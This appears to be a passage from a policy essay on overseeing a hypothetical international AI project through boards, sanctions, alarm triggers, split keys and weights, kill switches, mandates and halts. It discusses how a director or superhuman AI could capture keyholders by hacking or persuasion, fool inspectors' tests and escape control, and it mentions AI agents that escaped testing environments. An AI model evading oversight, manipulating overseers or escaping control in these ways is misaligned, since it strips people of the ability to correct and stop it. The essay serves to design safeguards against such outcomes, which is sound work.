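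There is also a case against the board. In their letter, the employees complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the firm found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It also found that the board had acted hastily, without a full inquiry, advance notice to key stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond. On this reading, four board members would have wrecked the company for reasons they refused to give, and employees and a business partner stopped them.

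Toner said the board kept its plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to undermine them. That is a fair reason for saying nothing beforehand, but it does not explain why the board said so little after dismissing him. OpenAI has published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the dismissal was justified.

The affair is still good evidence about sanctions, because the board's legal authority had little effect, whichever side was right. The company needed its staff and Microsoft's computers more than it needed the board's approval. According to WilmerHale, the board had not expected its decision to destabilize the company. The Joint AI Project's governing board could prepare better by choosing a successor in advance, securing the support of the project's suppliers, and publishing its evidence on the day it acts.

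The affair also shows that staff, who can refuse a leader's improper orders, can help keep him in power by refusing to work for his replacement. If AI had done the work at OpenAI, a threatened walkout would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed. The board could easily have enforced the dismissal if the AI obeyed it, but Altman could have ignored the dismissal if the AI obeyed him personally, unless somebody else controlled the computers.

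### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six American companies have since agreed to give their boards a larger role in overseeing AI. On September 29, 2026, their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI.

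Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models are supposed to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
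- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord is voluntary. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign.

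Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He did not say who would be on it or what powers it would have. On October 4 he named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is unclear whether the force has replaced the idea of a board. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no budget or legal authority of its own, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

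The force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and one of them is to build a reporting system. But they discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

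On December 3 the companies agreed to a schedule. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no clear penalty for missing a deadline.

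The accord could improve the flow of information inside these companies, and a board would find it awkward to ignore an auditor's written warning. But each company chooses its own auditor, and its own directors make the final decision. If they do nothing, the accord gives no outsider the right to step in. If they try to dismiss a popular chief executive, they may meet the same resistance OpenAI's board did.

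Other laws may supply part of what the accord lacks. Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can demand documents and sue companies for deceiving the public. A company could therefore face a penalty for falsely advertising that it had met the accord's terms. The FTC has already opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. The European Union's AI Act goes further and allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue, a serious threat to a company that needs European customers.

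### Referring violations to the UN Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency can withdraw its assistance from a country that breaks its nuclear commitments, but it cannot impose economic sanctions. Its board reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose them. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the effect of a report depends heavily on politics.

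The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, after finding that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. The council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in July and imposed its first sanctions in December. It later added more, and the United States and the European Union imposed much harsher ones of their own. Iran accepted limits on its program in 2015. By then it had about 19,000 enrichment centrifuges, up from a few hundred when the board reported it.

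North Korea's case shows what can happen when the council does not act. The agency reported North Korea to the council in February 2003, weeks after the country had expelled inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Council members expressed concern in April but took no action, partly because China opposed it. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on October 9, 2006. The council imposed sanctions five days later, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

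Iran also depended more on other countries than North Korea did. It sold oil around the world and used foreign banks, so many governments could pressure it. North Korea traded little except with China. An AI project that could supply most of its own needs would be closer to North Korea's position.

Even the successful referral was slow compared with the pace of AI research. More than ten months passed between the agency's report on Iran and the first sanctions. If the Joint AI Project's AI did a year's research every three months, the project would make about three and a half years of progress in that time.

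The 2015 agreement with Iran contained a way around the veto. If one of the other parties formally complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote, but none could use its veto to block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

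The Joint AI Project's treaty could use the same idea. If the board needed 14 of its 20 votes to dismiss the director, the support of seven governments would keep him in office. If he instead lost his post 30 days after a serious finding by the panel unless 14 governments voted to keep him, he would need twice as much support. This would make it much easier to remove a guilty director, but also an innocent one if the panel was wrong.

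### Acting before AI becomes decisive

North Korea's bomb made the country much harder to coerce, and decisive AI would protect its holder from coercion far more. The member states would therefore have to use their sanctions before the director had it. They might not recognize when the director was about to get it, so they would need to agree on warning signs in advance and act when those appeared.

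Forethought suggests making the first agreement on an international project temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after a set number of years. The satellite organization Intelsat began this way. With a fixed date, governments would not have to prove that anything had gone wrong before renegotiating, but this would be of little use if decisive AI arrived before then.

A trigger based on the AI's progress could respond sooner. For example, the treaty could pause expansion if AI doubled the pace of the project's research. But METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was too imprecise to show whether progress there had doubled. Such a trigger might therefore go off far too early or far too late.

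Early triggers would probably give more false alarms than true ones. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance in any quarter that the project is becoming dangerous, and the trigger goes off in 90 percent of dangerous quarters and 5 percent of safe ones. In 1,000 quarters it would give nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be real. The project would have about two false alarms every ten years.

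Even so, if a pause would prevent the harm, the trigger is worth having as long as the harm is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a pause. A takeover by the director or a misaligned AI would be vastly worse than that. But a pause could let a less careful rival catch up, and governments that had been through two false alarms might ignore a third.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how people respond to it. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming it had banned weapons, while UN inspectors were still looking for them. Investigators later found no stockpiles. Many people died because governments took a drastic step they could not undo.

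The member states could reduce this risk by making the first response small and reversible. An alarm might stop the project from adding chips for two weeks while a separate team ran a second test. If that test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 77 percent of the alarms it confirmed would be real, and the members could then suspend the director or the AI. The second test would also wrongly clear some dangerous projects, so requiring both tests to agree would catch only 81 percent of them. The tests might also fail in the same cases, particularly if the AI had learned to recognize both.

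The director would use each false alarm to argue for a looser trigger. The treaty could require a two-thirds vote to change the trigger, so that a few friendly governments could not loosen it for him. The members should also practice shutting the project down, perhaps once a year, because otherwise the person with the authority to cut the power might not know how to do it in a real emergency.

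## Limits that do not depend on overseers understanding the organization

Inspections, hearings and sanctions all require somebody to work out what the Joint AI Project is doing. A structural limit restricts what the project can do, whether or not anyone understands it. For example, American officers who launch nuclear missiles must turn keys at the same moment in switches too far apart for one person to reach, so neither can launch alone, even if nobody knows what either officer is thinking.

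There is a serious argument that once overseers are outmatched, watching is useless and only limits like this protect anyone. Overseers who cannot evaluate the project's work learn little from its records and do not know when to punish it, so their safeguards fail together, as Rost argues. Their own AI helps only if they can trust it, and they may be unable to tell whether they can. Watching could even do harm, because governments relax when deceived inspectors report no problems. By contrast, a project that cannot start a training run without six governments' consent is under some control even if its inspectors are ineffective.

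Whether this argument succeeds depends on how the limits would work, and several people have now designed some.

### Splitting the chips and the weights

Forethought has drafted a plan for a joint project, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organization that built the first global satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would not train the most advanced models outside the project without its permission.

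The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15 percent between them. Well-behaved countries would share another 10 percent, and later members could buy the remaining 23. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or amending the treaty, would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five other founders. Forethought wants voting power fixed in advance because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens.

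Voting rules do not restrain a country that holds all the infrastructure, so the plan puts half the data centers outside the United States and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide the means of decrypting them so that this would require six of the nine founding countries to cooperate.

Cryptographers have known how to divide a secret like this since 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Each person gets one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), which all lie on the line y = 7 + 3x. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single point is compatible with any secret, because a line can run from it to anywhere on that axis. If six people must cooperate, the secret goes on a curve that takes six points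 to determine.

This protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. Somebody has to decrypt the weights to run the AI, and an AI that does most of the project's research would be running all the time. Whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights unless the chips keep them hidden. Dividing the chips has a similar weakness. If the United States seized the data centers on its own soil, it would lose the other half of the project's compute. That might double the time a training run takes, but it would not prevent one.

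The kill switches are meant for that situation, but they conflict with another safety measure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends that a project run by the US government disconnect its training data centers from outside networks to prevent theft. That rules out a remote switch, so the president would have to order an official inside to stop the training. In a joint project, the members could station their own people at each site, but whoever controlled the site could remove them.

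The Forethought plan says that many of its details are certainly wrong, and raises concerns about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. It also concedes that its short list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but accepts this on the grounds that the United States would probably not join on less favorable terms. The allies would have some leverage, since they could threaten to withhold the equipment that chip factories need.

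### Several keyholders for dangerous actions

The member states could also require several people's consent for particular actions, such as connecting the AI to the internet or copying its weights. Suppose that five people hold keys and three must agree. The director has a 20 percent chance of capturing each keyholder, whether by persuasion, by blackmail or by breaking into the device that stores the key. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, his chance of capturing at least three is

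10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

The risk is 5.8 percent, less than a third of the risk with a single keyholder. But if one method captures either all five keyholders or none, the risk is 20 percent, the same as with one keyholder.

Superhuman AI would push the risk toward the higher figure. A human plotter usually has to find a different bribe or threat for each person, and any of them might report the attempt. An AI that is very good at hacking could look for one flaw in software that all five devices use. An AI that is very good at persuasion could write a single briefing for all five officials, and an argument that convinces one careful official may well convince others with the same training and information.

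The real risk would probably fall between the two figures. If half of each keyholder's 20 percent risk came from a method that captures everyone at once, the overall risk would be about 11 percent, and adding keyholders could not bring it below 10 percent. The member states would gain more by making the keyholders less alike. They could choose people from different countries, buy their devices from different makers, and give them advisers who do not all use the same AI. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that the official who can halt training have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The project's keyholders could follow the same rule.

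Requiring all five keyholders to consent would cut the independent risk to 0.03 percent but make the project much slower. If each keyholder were unreachable one day in ten, the project would be unable to act on 41 percent of days, compared with fewer than 1 percent if only three had to consent.

An emergency stop should require only a few keyholders, because the danger is that they fail to act. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a scheme in which several countries regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. The scheme is meant to let foreign countries resist an American seizure of an AI company, but it could also restrain a director. In one version, any two-thirds of the countries could halt the data centers by withholding their messages.

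With nine countries, six would have to stay silent to stop the AI, so a director who controlled four could keep it running. If he had an independent 20 percent chance of capturing each country's key, he would succeed 8.6 percent of the time. If three silent countries were enough, he would have to capture seven, and his chance would fall to 0.03 percent. But any three members could then shut the project down over an unrelated quarrel, or threaten to. A method that captured all nine keys at once would defeat either rule.

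### Narrow mandates and separate bodies

A narrow mandate limits what the project may use its AI for. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests limiting a central project to training models and testing their safety, while private companies adapt the models and sell them to everyone else. Member states could also bar the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertising or investing in media companies.

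This would make the budget negotiator's complaint much easier to decide. The director could not claim that he was using the AI properly to prepare for the talks, because the project would not be allowed to use it for budget talks at all. The inspectors would only need to establish that he had used it for them.

However, the project would have to run its strongest model to do research, and that model could do many other things. A mandate is a structural limit only if the project lacks the means to exceed it, for example because its research computers have no outside connection. Otherwise it is a rule that somebody has to enforce. There would also be good reasons to relax the mandate. Rost expects "structural and unrelenting" pressure to widen the mandate of an AI that outperforms every human institution. If the AI could help end a pandemic, few governments would insist that it stick to model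 training.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give a civilian board of technical experts binding authority over whether the project could train or use a model, but no say in how the government used AI against its rivals. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before and after the main stage of training, before staff first used the model, and before the model received access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe. Any worried employee could halt a training run, though a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

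Other parts of the design keep people from judging questions they have a stake in. One team would estimate the risk while others decided what to do about it. A separate office would track foreign progress, because the people building the AI might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made their own project less careful.

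The board still has to understand the evidence it receives, so this limit is only partly structural. But the project stops if the members are not convinced, so their confusion delays it instead of letting it continue unchecked. This is much better than an inspection panel that must prove wrongdoing before anything happens. One weakness is that a persuasive AI might help write the safety case.

Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and accepts that following these rules would in effect delay AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse also acknowledges that technical safety and strategy are hard to separate. The report does not cover the wider problem of concentrated power, but it recommends planning for an internal coup, which might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention to stop.

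### Expiry dates

Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for giving a project's founding rules an expiry date. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes under the interim agreements of 1964, in exchange for a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent. The American company that managed the system also lost that role.

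The United States, the dominant member, gave up control roughly on schedule. But it needed other countries' consent to build ground stations on their territory, and it wanted their goodwill in the Cold War. The satellites also gave it no way to overpower those countries, whereas decisive AI might give the organization that holds it a way to overpower the other members.

Under the plan for an AI version, the permanent rules would be due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought favors waiting because AI could help people design better institutions, but decisive AI might arrive before the deadline.

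*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines fixed expiry dates for agreements that restrict AI development. An expiry date is easy to verify and has many precedents. But the agreement may expire while AI is still dangerous, opponents know when to lobby, and developers can prepare to expand as soon as it ends. Finke suggests a five-year agreement during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

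The member states of the Joint AI Project should put expiry dates on the director's permissions and not on the limits he works under. If his permission to run the AI expires and they deadlock over renewing it, he has to stop. But if a ban on connecting the AI to the internet could expire, a deadlock over renewal would leave him free to connect it.

The expiry date should also have a physical effect where possible, because a director might ignore a date that exists only on paper. Researchers at RAND have studied chips that would work only with a current license, which could make a permission lapse automatically. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that these chips may take several years to develop and deploy.

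### Several competing projects

All these limits operate inside one project, whose leaders might abandon them. Forethought argues in its 2024 note that checks inside a single project are less robust than competition, because they are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company that mistreats its customers can lose them to a rival. Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, including hidden loyalties in one another's models.

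Governments could help keep the leading AI developer from getting too far ahead. They could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, a measure that counts both computing power and better algorithms. They could also require it to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best.

The main drawback of having several projects is that they may race and neglect safety for fear of losing, although regulation could restrain them and they may also compete to look responsible. The note's best guess is that merging Western projects would be harmful because it would concentrate power, but the note calls the question very uncertain. Forethought's 2026 plan tentatively favors a single international project, so the same small research group has published tentative arguments for both approaches.

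Competition also stops being a check if one project pulls far enough ahead. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and outsiders may not notice if the leader keeps its best models to itself.

### The case for ordinary companies

Bostrom would rely mainly on company and property law instead of creating a new international body. One or more companies would develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments around the world, including rivals of the host country. The host government would regulate the companies and could block an unsafe product, but it would promise not to nationalize them.

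The argument is that courts, shareholders and officials already know how to use these laws, and that powerful people who own shares would have a reason to defend the laws. The company and the government would each hold some power over the other. Governments could also begin at once, because several leading AI developers are already companies, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate.

Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect". It would give people in poor countries little influence, and rival governments might build their own AI anyway. If AI improved very quickly, ordinary regulation would be too slow, and much would depend on the judgement of whoever held the key positions. Bostrom intends the model for the period before full superintelligence and expects the world to need something different afterwards.

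A government can restrain a private AI company partly because it can seize one that becomes too powerful. Bostrom wants to make seizure difficult, to reassure investors and prevent the state from grabbing power, but the same protections would help a chief executive who was trying to grab power. A legal right to remove that executive may also not be enough. OpenAI's board had a clear right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but the company reinstated him within five days.

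### Not building superhuman AI

The most complete limit is not to build superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China and open to all countries. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about misaligned AI. A separate public statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and until the public strongly supports building it. According to Rost, the statement has more than 133,000 signatures.

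Scher and colleagues argue that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe, and that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable. They also expect some support from people who worry more about war, unemployment or concentrated power. Some companies hope AI will soon do the necessary safety research itself, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues think this might work but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble.

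One proposed agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Training some of the models available in 2025 had already taken four or five times the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using existing AI, and the halt might last for decades.

A halt would have large drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list many of them. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept the risk of abuse because they expect a race to superintelligence to give far more power to far fewer people. They also concede that the political will for a halt does not exist.

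A halt would avoid much of the oversight problem. The authority enforcing it would be powerful and would need its own overseers, but those overseers would be watching people no more capable than themselves. But the problem might return later, because one suggested condition for lifting the halt is the creation of a cautious, globally monitored AI project. Finke doubts that many governments would want to create an organization that could become so powerful compared with any one of them.

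### What somebody still has to watch

Each of these limits fails if nobody checks that it is in place.

| Limit | What overseers still have to check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Divided chips and weights | Where the chips are and who can decrypt the weights | Slower work; more sites to protect |
| Several keyholders | Who holds the keys, and whether anyone can bypass them | Delay and deadlock |
| Narrow mandate | What tasks the AI runs and what it connects to | Lost benefits |
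| Expiry date | Whether the permission has really lapsed | Disruption; lobbying near the date |
| Separate builders and users | Whether the builder uses its AI for anything but research and testing | Coordination between more organizations |
| Competing projects | Whether rivals are independent and close in ability | Racing |
| No superhuman AI | Chips, large training runs and research | Benefits forgone; intrusive inspection |

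Most of these facts are much simpler than the ones the inspectors had to judge before. A person can count chips, or confirm that a keyholder still has her key, without following an AI's reasoning. Overseers should therefore rely less on understanding the AI's work, as the strong argument against watching holds. But limits are not a substitute for watching, contrary to that argument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise treats verification as necessary even for an agreement to slow down or stop.

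Some of the facts are still hard to check. To confirm that nobody can bypass a lock, inspectors have to rule out flaws in its software, and a superhuman AI might find one they missed. A halt is also hard to check because governments would have to watch research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run needing 1,000 chips today would need about 37 in three years and 12 in four. The agreement they propose would let people keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, without monitoring. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

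They would therefore ban the research that makes such progress possible. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, and governments could interview them, gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. But an idea is much easier to hide than a data center. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that governments may want to ban research that would weaken the inspections themselves, such as ways to train AI on scattered computers.

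Keyholders also need information. When the director asks permission to connect the AI to a hospital network, the keyholders must judge whether the request is reasonable, relying mostly on what the project tells them. Refusing everything they don't understand is safe but gives up much of what the project is for. If they approve whatever looks urgent, their keys provide little protection. Good inspectors and AI of their own would help them approve more of the harmless requests, so the other kinds of oversight are still useful when limits are in place.

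### How limits wear away

Governments often reserve the right to withdraw from a treaty in an emergency. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defenses, let either side withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States did so in 2002. Finke recommends that an AI agreement let members withdraw with four months' notice, because a country outside the agreement might build a large data center that quickly. If there were no such country, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. In the Joint AI Project, AI does a year's research in three months, so it would do sixteen months' worth during a four-month notice period.

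A director might not need a real emergency, because he could exaggerate a foreign threat or offer cures and economic growth in exchange for looser rules. If his AI persuaded enough governments, they could legally vote to remove the limits. Forethought's supermajority requirements would make this harder, but the keyholder calculation applies to governments too, and the same argument might persuade several of them at once.

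The member states could make it easier to tighten a limit than to loosen one. A stricter rule might take effect immediately, and a looser one only after a year's delay and approval by national parliaments. During that year, people outside the negotiations could look for flaws in the director's case. However, a mistaken limit would also stay in force for at least a year, even if it was blocking something valuable.

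None of these limits would bind a project that already had decisive AI. Forethought asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and said it had not seen a plan that seemed nearly robust enough. Members therefore have to act while they can still enforce the limits, by installing the switches, dividing the weights and giving people outside the director's control the means to cut the power.

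The time to act may be shorter for a halt. Scher and colleagues want it to begin before anyone trains a model that can do much of AI research itself. After that, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections. METR estimates that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic considerably in 2026, so such a model may be close.

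### Slower decisions and less careful rivals

Opponents of divided control say it would slow the project when speed matters. A committee of governments might take days to approve a defense against a cyberattack that lasts minutes. It could approve some defensive actions in advance, but it could not foresee every attack, and a director might describe his own attack as defense.

A slow project might also lose its lead to someone less careful. Bostrom argues that a developer has less room to pause for safety if a "less scrupulous" rival is close behind. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. Someone who thinks a global halt is impossible could use the same estimate to argue for fewer restraints.

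Losing a race to a careless developer could be worse than winning it with an imperfectly supervised project. But a project can exaggerate its rivals' progress to escape supervision, so the members need their own evidence of how close the rivals are. They should also ask how much delay each limit causes. Moving half the chips abroad might slow every training run, whereas an emergency switch causes almost no delay until somebody uses it.

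Forethought would give the joint project a large enough lead over its rivals to slow down safely. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. The lead would give its overseers more time, but it would also mean that fewer people outside the project could resist the director if the limits failed. Making the project sell its older models to rivals would reduce that danger, but would also shorten the time it could safely spend on checks.
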